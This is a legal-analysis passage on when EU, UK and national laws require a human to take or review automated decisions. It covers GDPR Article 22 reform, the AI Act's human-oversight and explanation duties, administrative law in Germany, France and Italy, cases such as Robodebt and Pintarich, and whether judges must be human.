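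AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, objected that the Commission was moving away from a general ban, and European Digital Rights, or EDRi (2026), criticised the shift from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The objection is logically weaker than it sounds, since a rule that allows something only under three conditions forbids it otherwise. But the change in form could still matter in court, because the court in SCHUFA read the present wording as a prohibition, and judges tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly.

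The new contract exception is the more serious loss. If it no longer matters whether a person could have made the decision, an online lender may have to prove little more than that it needs some way to decide on loans.

The proposal then went to the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to Article 22, but part of the proposal returned in the spring. The Council's April note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), explains that the second draft preserved "the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions". However, recital 38 again said that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could also make it.

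In the draft of 21 May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), the article again gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and repeats the three safeguards. The recital keeps the sentence about decisions that a human could also take. According to a Presidency note in June, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), the fourth draft left both unchanged. The drafts thus met the objection to the structure but kept the Commission's view of "necessary" in the preamble. A recital cannot override an article, but courts do use recitals to interpret ambiguous words, and a bank accused of automating needlessly would cite this one in its defence.

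Issues other than Article 22 held up the negotiations. Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents* identifies the three subjects in its title as the main open issues. Many governments also complained about the lack of an impact assessment, especially for changes to the definition of personal data and the cookie rules. Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU regulations* reports that the governments' ambassadors were due to approve a negotiating position in June, but the item was removed from their agenda. BSA, a software trade association, complained in May that the Council drafts, by contrast, rolled back the simplification of the GDPR by deleting key Commission proposals.

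The governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026 and announced it in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Summaries by the Society for Computers & Law (SCL) and in Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) describe changes to several parts of the GDPR but do not mention Article 22. The governments may have kept the modest wording of the spring or dropped the subject altogether. The June draft is not a safe guide to the October text. The Presidency left a proposed article on using personal data for AI out of the June draft, but the October text includes a version of it, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*.

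Two European Parliament committees had adopted a draft report by about the time of the June delay, according to Il Sole 24 Ore, but on 24 November Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) still described Parliament's position as pending. The Paypers, citing the privacy group noyb, reports that most members of the centre-right European People's Party lean towards looser digital rules, while the centre-left has defended the existing rules and far-right groups increasingly oppose the proposals. EU leaders want to finish all their simplification packages by the end of 2027, according to Lewis Silkin. The current Article 22 applies until a new law takes effect.

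### Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act

Britain has gone further than the Commission proposed. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Article 22A keeps the test of meaningful human involvement, and anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling.

Article 22B keeps a ban only for significant decisions that rely wholly or partly on sensitive data. The ban does not apply if the person gives explicit consent. It also does not apply if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. For other significant decisions, the controller needs only an ordinary legal basis for using personal data, which can be its own legitimate interests if the person's interests do not outweigh them.

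In Britain, the employer with forty applicants could therefore let software reject thirty of them without arguing that this was necessary or asking for consent. Article 22C would then require it to tell them about the decisions, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. The British rule is better than the EU rule in one respect, because its safeguards apply whatever the legal basis, including where a statute authorises the decision.

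The argument for the British approach is that it directs human effort to the decisions people dispute. A company does not have to pay staff to confirm thousands of undisputed decisions, and a reviewer with ten contested files can give each one proper attention. But like any review on request, it misses the errors nobody disputes. If software wrongly refuses a hundred people and ten of them ask for a review, ninety errors remain even if the reviewer gets every case right. Under a ban, errors can be corrected without a complaint, though an employee who reads every file beforehand may still miss them.

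Article 22D adds some uncertainty because it allows the Secretary of State to specify by regulation when human involvement counts as meaningful. If a future minister declared that a brief check by an employee was enough, decisions checked in this way would no longer count as solely automated, and the people affected would lose the safeguards in Article 22C without a new Act of Parliament.

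## What does the EU AI Act require of human overseers?

The GDPR and its British successor determine when a person must take part in a decision, but they contain few rules about the tools that person uses. The AI Act covers those tools by placing duties on the companies that build high-risk AI systems and the organisations that use them. These duties do not apply until December 2027.

### What the provider has to build

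Article 14 requires providers to make human oversight possible, according to the text published by the European Commission. This oversight aims to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and where it is used.

Suppose a software company sells a tool that reads CVs and gives each applicant a suitability score from 0 to 100. A retailer buys it to sort 500 applications for twenty jobs. Paragraph 4 of Article 14 lists five things that the software company must enable the retailer's overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

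- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults, such as low scores for CVs that applicants have translated from another language;
- remain aware of automation bias, especially if the system makes recommendations to people who then decide;
- interpret the output correctly, since a score of 62 may not mean a 62% chance of doing the job well;
- disregard, override or reverse any output, or decide not to use the system in a particular case;
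- intervene in its operation or stop it safely, which for a CV tool might mean that no rejection letters go out until somebody restarts it.

An inspector could check much of this by examining the product, for example to see whether it has an override button. Awareness of automation bias is harder to inspect because it is a state of mind. Paragraph 4 requires only that overseers be *able* to do these things. It does not specify how often they must use the override button, or on which files.

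### Two people for a face match

Remote biometric identification is the only case in which Article 14 requires people to check every result before anyone acts on it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that such a system identifies people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database. A border gate that only compares a traveller's face with her passport photo does not count, but one that also compares it with a criminal database does.

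If a stadium may lawfully use such cameras and they flag a visitor as a banned fan, two competent, trained people with the authority to decide must separately verify the match before staff turn him away. The checks are presumably separate because a second guard who has heard the first one's verdict may simply repeat it.

The double check does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate, although a false match in these settings can deprive someone of their liberty. The European Commission's *Article 26* partly fills this gap with a rule for deployers. When the police search recorded footage for a suspect's face, they may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output. They must also request authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority, beforehand or within 48 hours, unless they are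 making an initial identification from objective facts linked to the offence. The ban on relying solely on the output closely resembles Article 22 of the GDPR, and a single officer's judgement could satisfy it.

### What the deployer has to add

The software company builds the controls, but the retailer, as the deployer, must assign people to use them. Under Article 26(2), those people must have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The list does not include time, unlike the working test for meaningful involvement under the GDPR. "Support" could reasonably include time, but Article 26 largely leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff.

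The retailer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the tool and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the tool may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities.

The retailer must tell applicants that it is using the tool on them, even if the tool only assists a recruiter who makes the final choice. Before using a high-risk system on its existing workers, an employer must tell them and their representatives.

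The Act originally also required providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among their staff. According to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026), the text agreed in May 2026 requires them only to take measures to support AI literacy, without guaranteeing a specific level for each person. Article 26(2) is stricter for overseers, who must have the competence they need.

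### An explanation, but no second look

The European Commission's *Article 86* entitles a rejected applicant to a clear and meaningful explanation from the retailer of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the retailer based its decision on the system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. She must also consider the decision's effect on her harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. On this wording, she does not have to prove the harm first.

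Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes with a machine's help, so it fills part of the gap that Metikoš criticised after the Uber and Ola rulings. In those cases, the drivers had a right to an explanation only if the court found that the decisions were solely automated. But Article 86 applies only if other EU law does not already provide the same right. If the CV tool rejects an applicant without a recruiter's involvement, she has to rely on the GDPR and the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment.

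Article 86 helps applicants most when an employer or bank keeps a competent person in the procedure, because Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply then. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, probably underestimates this benefit. It argues that Article 86 may have limited practical impact because it is overshadowed by the GDPR right and covers only high-risk systems.

The more serious weakness is that Article 86 does not oblige the retailer to reconsider its decision after explaining it. The European consumer organisation BEUC insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. But the retailer may tell an applicant that her score of 41 counted heavily against her and do nothing more. The Act gives her no right to have a person decide her case or look at it again.

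### One hiring tool under two laws

Suppose the retailer lets the tool reject the 400 lowest-scoring applicants automatically. A trained manager watches the overall figures, checks a sample of files and can override any result or stop the process. Article 14 probably permits this, even though nobody reads most of the 400 CVs.

Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), usually recommends that in high-risk uses a person validate each of the system's actions before it takes effect, because damage to fundamental rights can be hard to undo. Its guide to human oversight calls this person "in the loop". A person "on the loop" supervises afterwards and can reverse what the system did. The guide is not binding, and it leaves the choice between the two to the deployer.

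The GDPR protects the 400 rejected applicants more strongly than the AI Act does. Their rejections are solely automated, so the retailer needs one of the exceptions in Article 22(2). The contract exception is doubtful because a small team could read all 500 applications in a few days. If the retailer relies on contract or consent, applicants can insist that a person review the result, and they can contest it. The AI Act gives them neither right, but it requires the software company to build a stop button and the retailer to keep logs for six months, which Article 22 does not.

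Now suppose the retailer has a recruiter read all 500 files next to the scores, with enough time and authority to disagree. Article 22 of the GDPR and its right to human intervention no longer apply. The AI Act duties do not change, and applicants she rejects on the basis of the scores can ask for an explanation under Article 86.

A recruiter can complete her training, know about automation bias and still accept every score. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that an organisation can comply with Articles 14 and 26 and still take a solely automated decision. On their reading of the SCHUFA judgment, a decision is solely automated if the machine's output was decisive, even if the person responsible had real power to decide otherwise. The Court did not go that far, because it never examined what the bank's staff could do. But their conclusion also holds under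 the ordinary test of meaningful involvement, because the recruiter's training does not show that she took part in the decision.

National law may protect employees more than the Act does. Article 2(11), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows member states to adopt rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers, and to encourage collective agreements with such rules. A country could, for example, require a human decision on every dismissal.

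### How a system leaves the high-risk class

The duties in Articles 14, 26 and 86 apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists the uses that normally make a system high-risk, including recruitment. But Article 6(3) allows a provider to exempt a listed system that meets at least one of four conditions, which describe systems that do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The Commission's draft guidelines illustrate these conditions.

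| The system is intended to | Could be exempt | Not exempt on this ground |
|---|---|---|
| perform a narrow procedural task | sorting school applications by the grade applied for | marking documents as "useful" or "less useful" |
| improve the result of a completed human activity | flagging contradictions in finished work | proposing a substantially different result |
| detect patterns in earlier decisions, or deviations from them | comparing completed benefit checks with past practice | proposing a new assessment based on those patterns |
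| prepare for an assessment | finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefit claim | recommending how to decide the claim |

A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means using automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their reliability or performance at work. The CV tool does this when it scores applicants, so it remains high-risk. In *AI Act Update*, Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Skadden, also interpret the draft as covering CV scoring even where a human recruiter makes the final hiring decision.

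According to the draft, a person's presence in the procedure does not change what a system is for, so it does not affect whether the system falls under Annex III. The provider therefore cannot make the tool low-risk by requiring a human sign-off. The person's role matters only as evidence for the exemption, for instance if it shows that the system just prepares the file.

This makes the Act harder to avoid than Article 22 of the GDPR, and it gives employers no reason to invent a human role to escape its duties.

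The European Commission's draft also covers systems that providers split into harmless-looking parts. For example, one module might extract facts from a CV, another compare them with the job advertisement and a third rank the results. The draft treats the three as a single system if their joint output materially influences the decision. The same applies to AI agents that work through linked actions.

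The provider of a general-purpose chatbot might not market it for hiring. Under the general part of the draft, the European Commission would still treat the chatbot as high-risk if the provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. If the provider clearly excludes them and a retailer has the chatbot rank job applicants anyway, the retailer may take on the provider's obligations, including those in Article 14.

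The provider assesses whether its own system is exempt, and no authority has to approve the exemption in advance. The provider documents its reasons and registers the system in an EU database. Laux and Ruschemeier see a gap, particularly for systems that detect deviations from earlier decisions. The exemption for these systems relies on proper human review, but a reviewer prone to automation bias may simply adopt what the system suggests, and Article 14 does not protect against this once the system is exempt.

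The draft, which appeared a year after their paper, partly answers this. It says that a proper review must be meaningful and comprehensive, and must consider both the elements of the original assessment and the system's result. A provider can include this in its instructions, but when it registers the exemption it cannot know whether its customers' staff will follow them.

The guidelines may still change. The Commission published them on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that there is no formal timetable for adopting them, and that even the final version will not bind courts.

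### Awareness without a measure

Laux and Ruschemeier think Article 14 may be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they doubt that its wording will achieve much. A provider could treat the duty as a notice requirement and do no more than add a page on automation bias to the manual.

Laux and Ruschemeier also object that Article 14 mentions automation bias only in the provider's obligations. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but workload, training and the consequences of disagreeing with the system depend on the deployer. They therefore argue that the competence and training required by Article 26(2) should include awareness of automation bias. This reading is plausible, but Article 26(2) does not mention automation bias.

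Automation bias is also hard to prove. A single wrong decision is rarely enough to prove that the bias caused it, because the overseer may have had her own reasons for agreeing with the machine. Psychologists usually establish the bias through experiments with many decisions, and reconstructing such an experiment for a lawsuit would be slow and expensive.

It may also be unclear what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which a provider considers a hiring tool fair if the selection rate for a minority group is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the tool selects four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the tool fails the provider's own test. An overseer who lets the result stand may have deferred to the machine, or she may have judged, defensibly, that a difference of one person among twenty is weak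 evidence of unfairness. EU discrimination law does not require her to apply the provider's threshold.

The best reply starts from the first paragraph of Article 14, which requires that people can oversee the system *effectively*, a word Laux and Ruschemeier themselves rely on. If oversight must be effective, a warning that changes nobody's behaviour is not enough, and the provider has to take measures that make automation bias less likely.

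AESIA's guide suggests testing such measures with a "forced error" mode, which the provider builds to deliberately produce some wrong outputs in a test environment. The deployer then records whether its staff notice them. In one example, the system proposes an amount of aid that does not fit a family's income and needs, and the official has to mark the proposal as wrong and give the correct range. The Dutch data protection authority suggested a similar test for GDPR reviewers, using misleading outputs, but in AESIA's version the company that sells the system would supply the means to run it.

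This reply answers much of the objection about proof. A regulator could ask whether the company ever tested its overseers, how many planted errors they caught and what it did about a poor result, without having to establish what an overseer was thinking when she rejected a particular applicant. Laux and Ruschemeier also mention time stamps in the logs, which could show whether she spent seconds or minutes on a file.

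Neither Article 14 nor AESIA's guide sets a minimum share of planted errors that overseers must catch in a test. Overseers may also be more careful in a test than in their everyday work. Experiments on automation bias can help set a realistic standard, but lawmakers or standards bodies would still have to choose one.

Laux and Ruschemeier also warn of the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, which is the tendency to distrust a machine even when it is more accurate than a person. Article 14 does not mention it. A provider worried only about automation bias might encourage overseers to reject too many outputs, harming applicants whom the tool had judged correctly.

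### Dates, standards and penalties

Lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit and benefits, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as lifts and toys, they moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to Digital Watch, the reasons given in the compromise text were late standards, late guidance and unprepared national authorities.

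The start date of the right to an explanation is less clear. The *Article 86* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026, the date in the original Act. Even if the amendment left that date unchanged, the right applies only to systems that are high-risk under Annex III, and the rule that classifies them as high-risk now starts in December 2027. An applicant who relied on Article 86 before then would face the objection that the system was not yet legally high-risk.

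Technical standards are supposed to turn Article 14 into specifications that engineers can follow. The one on logging, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1, was still in development when AESIA revised its guide in December 2025. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to current research on automation bias, so companies have to update their methods as the evidence changes. They also suggest a checklist of the bias's causes and remedies, verified by psychologists, which would be cheaper than testing every oversight arrangement by experiment.

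Breaches of Article 14 can lead to substantial fines under Article 99. National market surveillance authorities may also re-examine a provider's claim that its system is exempt from the high-risk rules, order the provider to comply with them, and fine the provider if it misclassified the system to avoid them.

Older systems may be exempt from these duties for much longer. According to the European Commission's draft, the Act covers high-risk systems already on the market before a cut-off date only if their design later changes significantly. The draft gives the cut-off as 2 August 2026, the original start date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A benefits agency that bought its software in 2025 could therefore use it for five years before Article 14 requires a way to override it.

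## Which government decisions must an official take?

The AI Act regulates how people supervise a high-risk system, but it mostly leaves open whether a public authority may let a system decide at all. National administrative law often settles that, and in many countries the answer depends on how much choice the law gives the official.

In a rule-bound decision, the law fixes the outcome once the official knows the facts. If a driver has the right papers and insurance, the office has to register her car. In a discretionary decision, the official has a choice, so two careful officials could lawfully reach opposite conclusions on the same file. Australia's tax commissioner, for instance, "may" cancel interest on an overdue tax bill if special circumstances make that fair and reasonable.

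The usual argument for automating only rule-bound decisions is that programmers can write the rule into the software and a court can later check whether the software followed it. Lawmakers grant discretion when they cannot write such a rule, and they expect somebody to consider the person's circumstances. German lawyers call this *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, fairness in the individual case.

### Germany: no discretion for machines

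Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act restricts when an authority may issue an administrative decision entirely by machine. It took effect on 1 January 2017, according to the legal scholars Ludwigs and Velling. Under the text reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, a legal provision must permit the automation, and the authority must have neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation. Discretion is a choice about what to do, such as whether to order the demolition of an illegal building. A margin of appreciation is latitude in judging whether a legal condition is met, such as whether a candidate's answers in an oral exam were good enough to pass. Courts can review such judgements only to a limited extent.

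The first condition stops agencies from automating on their own initiative, and lawmakers have rarely given permission. *Germany* (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, 2026) lists broadcasting fee notices and vehicle registration as two of the few practical examples. The provision on fee notices, Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, repeats that there must be no discretion or margin of appreciation. Scholars also cite traffic lights, whose signals count as administrative orders in German law.

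The second condition is less clear when a statute uses a vague concept, such as when it requires an official to decide whether a "prevailing public interest" exists. If the courts can fully review her answer, she has no margin of appreciation, and the law treats the decision as rule-bound even though no simple program could make it. Some scholars would therefore exclude decisions involving such concepts from automation, but Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer find no support for this in the section's legislative history.

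An agency's internal guidelines sometimes tell officials how to use their discretion in every ordinary case. Software could easily apply such guidelines, and German scholars treat automating these decisions as a borderline case. Allowing it generally would be risky, because an agency could then turn any discretionary power into a rule by issuing guidelines. Automation is easier to defend if the facts of a case leave the official only one lawful outcome.

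Other German laws are more permissive. The tax and social security codes allow full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. Guckelberger (2024) points out in *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen* that these codes let the authority itself decide whether to automate. An official handles a tax return if the risk software flags it, a random check selects it, or the taxpayer requests this in a special field on the form. Bavaria's digital act of 2022 drops the restrictions of section 35a. Authorities there must regularly check that their algorithms are appropriate and objective, and must offer advice and hearings offline.

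An authority that breaches section 35a acts unlawfully, but its decision usually remains valid until someone challenges it, and the courts may overlook the breach as a mere procedural error. But if the machine decided a matter that required discretion, the decision may be void. A more specific statute can also depart from section 35a, so Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer describe the section as mainly a caution to lawmakers.

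It also applies only to *fully* automated decisions. German law has few barriers to decision support, and Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer warn that automation bias may lead officials to stop exercising their discretion.

### France: rules fixed in advance

In France, whether an official must take a decision depends mainly on how the algorithm works. Parliament amended the 1978 data protection act in 2018 to let administrations base individual decisions solely on an algorithm. A group of senators challenged the change before the constitutional court, arguing that officials would give up their power to assess individual situations and that, with self-learning algorithms, the administration would not even know which rules it had applied.

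The court upheld the provision in the Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC* (2018). It reasoned that the algorithm would assess each person's situation only according to rules and criteria that the administration had defined beforehand. The court also relied on three conditions:

- The decision must state that it rests on an algorithm, and the administration must explain the algorithm's main characteristics on request. If secrecy rules prevent this, the algorithm cannot be the sole basis of the decision.
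- The person must be able to appeal to the administration, which may not rely exclusively on the algorithm when it decides the appeal.
- The algorithm must not process sensitive data, such as data on health or political opinions.

The administration must also have enough control over the algorithm and its changes to explain to the person, in detail and in terms she can understand, how the algorithm was used in her case. The court concluded that the administration cannot base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules, unless it checks and validates the revisions. For example, an agency could have software learn from last year's cases, as long as its staff examine and approve the new rules before applying them.

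The duty to explain comes from parliament, where an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale cited deep learning as an example of technology that the administration cannot explain. All these conditions apply only when the algorithm decides alone. According to a report on the French government's Vie publique website, courts and researchers have questioned how much people really contribute to decisions that authorities call "partially automated". The report mentions complaints about Affelnet, which allocates pupils to upper secondary schools.

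### Air passengers: a person checks every match

The EU Court of Justice set a similar limit on self-learning systems in June 2022, in *Ligue des droits humains*. The case concerned the EU directive on passenger name records, the data that airlines collect when people book flights. Each country's passenger information unit looks for people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime by comparing these data with police databases and with criteria fixed in advance. The directive requires someone to review every positive match individually "by non-automated means", as European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive* explains.

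The Court acknowledged that the software produced a fairly substantial number of false positives and held that the system's suitability essentially depended on the review working properly. According to an analysis on Verfassungsblog (2023), the Court therefore required member states to give reviewers clear and precise rules and to have the reviews documented. These requirements were meant to prevent discrimination and to keep units in different countries from treating similar passengers differently.

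A passenger unit must tell its reviewers what to look for. Article 22 of the GDPR has no comparable requirement, so a bank's loan officer decides for herself what makes a low credit score wrong. Giving reviewers a list makes their work easier to check, but it may also make the work more mechanical, since an analyst who ticks off a list can miss an innocent explanation that isn't on it.

*A Directive altered beyond recognition* quotes the Court as ruling out self-learning technology that can modify the assessment process, the criteria or their weighting "without human intervention or review". The Court added that AI's opacity might make it impossible to understand why a program had picked someone out, which would deprive that person of an effective remedy in court.

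The EU Court's ruling is stricter than the French one in one respect. French administrations may use an algorithm that revises itself as decision support, but the EU Court ruled out self-revision without review, even though a person checks every match. If the criteria keep changing, the reviewer cannot know which criteria to check a match against.

Neither ruling clearly bans a model that engineers train once and that does not revise its rules while in use. But people may be unable to explain why such a model selected a particular passenger. The EU Court's point about opacity would still count against it, and so would the French duty to explain if the model decided alone.

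### Italy: a person in every significant decision

The Italian courts reached their position through disputes over the education ministry's use of an algorithm to assign schoolteachers to posts across the country. The regional administrative court of Lazio held that running an administrative procedure by computer was incompatible with the legal order and with people's rights. In 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, corrected that view in another case on teacher assignments, according to *Italy* (Galetta and D'Ancona, 2026).

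The Council of State accepted algorithms but attached principles to their use. Its ruling 8472 of December 2019 set out one of them, that the algorithm may not be the only basis of a decision. AteneoWeb's *Algoritmi in ambito amministrativo* summarises this principle in wording close to that of Article 22 of the GDPR, but mentions none of that article's exceptions.

The Italian principle requires a person even in decisions that involve no discretion, whereas Germany lets a machine make those alone. The principle is hard to apply strictly. Two months earlier, the Council of State had approved the automated marking of answer sheets in a public service competition, because the marking left no room for discretion and protected the candidates' anonymity. The two rulings are consistent if the marking is only one step in a procedure that people otherwise run.

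Italy is also more open than Germany to AI in discretionary decisions. Galetta and D'Ancona read Italy's 2023 public contracts code as not excluding AI from such decisions. Under Article 14 of the AI law of September 2025, public bodies are to use AI to work faster and improve their services, while ensuring that people know how it works and that its use is traceable. Galetta and D'Ancona think the law confirms an older view in which technology supports decisions for which human officials remain responsible.

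Much then depends on whether the official actually makes the decision. In a 2025 ruling quoted in Benelli's *I sistemi di IA nella giurisprudenza* (2025), the Council of State distinguished algorithmic decisions from algorithms that merely support decisions "strictly" entrusted to people. It regarded the second kind as ordinary office computing. An agency therefore has good reason to describe its software as support, however its staff use the output.

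### When the rule itself is wrong

The German rule is meant to protect people from having machines make decisions that require judgement. Two notorious failures involved decisions that the rule doesn't cover, which were supposed to be simple calculations.

Australia's Robodebt scheme of the 2010s was meant to find welfare recipients who had earned more than they reported. The software took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year, although benefits depended on what they earned each fortnight. A student who worked full-time in the summer and claimed benefits only during term could therefore appear to owe money. In 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated this way was not valid. A rule like section 35a would probably not have prevented this, because calculating a debt is not normally a matter of discretion, and an official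 who used the same average would have made the same mistake.

South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for people with no income and no other grant. It paid 370 rand a month, about $23. The legal scholar Gaffley describes how regulations of April 2022 allowed only online applications and often treated the automated result as final. The system checked applicants' bank accounts and government databases. It could count any deposit as income, even a loan or money the applicant was holding for someone else. Some of the databases were outdated and full of errors.

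The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022. Gaffley attributes the drop to the new application process, though the figures do not show how many of the excluded people were entitled to the grant. The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the movement #PayTheGrants went to court in 2023. In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. The government appealed, and the case was awaiting a hearing in the Supreme Court of Appeal when Gaffley wrote.

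Lesser-known parts of the European rules would have helped these applicants more than the distinction between rules and discretion. When a German authority automates its decisions, it must still consider relevant facts that the person supplies and the automated procedure would miss, such as a letter explaining that a deposit was a loan. In France, the administration must decide an appeal without relying exclusively on the algorithm. South African applicants could appeal only online. The EU Court's requirement of clear criteria would also have forced somebody to write down when a deposit counts as income.

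### A letter that nobody had decided to send

A law that requires an official to decide must also define what deciding involves. An Australian court addressed this question in 2018, in a case that was unusual because the taxpayer was defending the computer's output.

Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1,157,000, of which roughly A$335,000 was interest, and he asked it to cancel the interest. After speaking with him, a tax officer entered information into a template for bulk letters. The resulting letter of December 2014 said the office would accept A$839,115.43 by the end of January, a "payout figure" that included interest. The officer had not read the letter before it went out, and he later testified that he had not meant to include the sentence about interest. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed from his bank and paid on time. The tax office then said it had sent the letter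 by mistake, and demanded most of the interest.

All three judges in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) agreed that the letter, on its natural reading, settled the whole debt, but two ruled against Pintarich. They held that a decision to cancel interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The officer had never reached a conclusion about the interest, so there was no decision. Legalwise Seminars' *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* reports that an attempt to take the case to the High Court failed.

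The third judge, Justice Kerr, thought the majority's idea of a decision was becoming outdated, since government departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk. He would have asked whether the agency had produced the letter through its normal practices and whether people outside the agency would take it for a decision. Otherwise, he warned, an agency could disown a letter simply by saying that its officer had meant something else.

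He has the better argument. In this case, requiring a human mind protected the agency from its own software rather than protecting people from machines. The requirement could also hurt people whom a machine refuses, because judicial review normally requires a decision to challenge. *Deliberation and automation*, an article on the case, argues for a more flexible reading of "decision" in the Australian judicial review statute. Parliament can also solve the problem directly, as it did in Australia's business names law, which treats a computer's decision as the agency's own.

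### When a language model drafts the reasons

The software behind these rules mostly follows fixed steps. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer note that German authorities mainly use deterministic algorithms, which suit standardised decisions. Unlike older programs, a language model given a request like Pintarich's could discuss the taxpayer's illness, weigh it against his late returns and draft a page of reasons for refusing to cancel the interest.

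Under section 35a, the quality of that page makes no difference, because the condition is a legal one. A machine may not take the decision alone if the statute gives the authority a choice. This is the right result if discretion exists to make someone answerable for the choice. It is harder to defend if the rule was made only because computers could not handle vague standards, since that reason gets weaker as models improve. The German tax and social codes can adapt more easily because their only test is whether a case gives officials a reason to step in.

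Under the French conditions, the administration would have to explain how the algorithm handled the taxpayer's case, and the model's own draft may not do that. If the supplier replaces the model during the year, the administration would also have to make sure it controls the new version too. A model that drafts refusals on its own would probably fail these conditions, even if every refusal looked reasonable.

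An agency can avoid most of these difficulties by having an official sign the draft. In Germany the decision is then no longer fully automated, in France it is no longer based solely on the algorithm, and in Italy the agency can say that the model only supported the decision. The signature therefore matters much more legally than it did when software only calculated fees.

An official's signature should not be enough by itself to show that she made the decision. Justice Kerr compared the letter Pintarich received to one that an officer dictates, gets back with an error and signs without checking. He thought such a letter still binds the agency, and it should, because the recipient cannot know how carefully anyone read it. But the agency can be bound even if the official did not use her discretion. If the statute gives her a choice and she signs a refusal without reading it, the agency has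 issued a decision, but an unlawful one, because nobody made the choice the law required. Under the GDPR, the same signature would be token review.

A court could examine whether the official made the choice by looking for the same evidence of involvement as under the GDPR and by asking her what would have led her to cancel the interest. An official who considered the case should be able to answer from the file, for example that a medical certificate covering the months of delay would have changed the outcome. If she can only repeat the draft, the model probably made the choice. The test becomes harder to pass as the number of drafts she has to review grows.

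## Must a judge be a human being?

An official may have to decide a tax matter herself because the statute gives her a choice. The rule for judges is usually broader. In many countries, a human must make the judgment even when the law allows only one outcome. This rule may come from a constitution that entrusts judging to judges, a statute that restricts automated judgments, or a court's own policy. Its source determines who can change it. A supreme court can withdraw its own policy, and a parliament can usually repeal a statute by simple majority, but amending the German constitution takes a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

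### Germany's constitution

Article 92 of the German constitution entrusts judicial power to "the judges". Germany's senior court presidents (Präsidentinnen und Präsidenten der Oberlandesgerichte, 2026) conclude that no court may let an algorithm make the final decision in a judge's place, and that the judge must make it directly and answer for it. They add that the parties have a right to be heard by the judge who decides, which rules out fully automated proceedings. The federal justice ministry also insists that a human make the final decision, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence in court*.

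Article 92 covers only judging, which is part of what courts do. It does not apply to *Rechtspfleger*, the judicial officers who handle matters such as land registration. German courts have long used machines to issue payment orders without examining whether the creditor is right. A debtor who objects can have a judge decide the dispute. Even under a strict constitution, then, a machine can handle uncontested claims.

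Article 97 guarantees judges' independence, and in practice it may protect them more than the ban on robot judges does. The court presidents read it as covering the hearing, the taking of evidence and the drafting of the judgment as well as the decision itself. A court administration therefore may not require judges to use particular decision-support tools, or pressure them to do so indirectly, for instance through staffing formulas or performance reviews that assume judges use AI. The court presidents also object to making judges justify every departure from a system's output. A bank clerk who is marked down for every override has no comparable constitutional protection.

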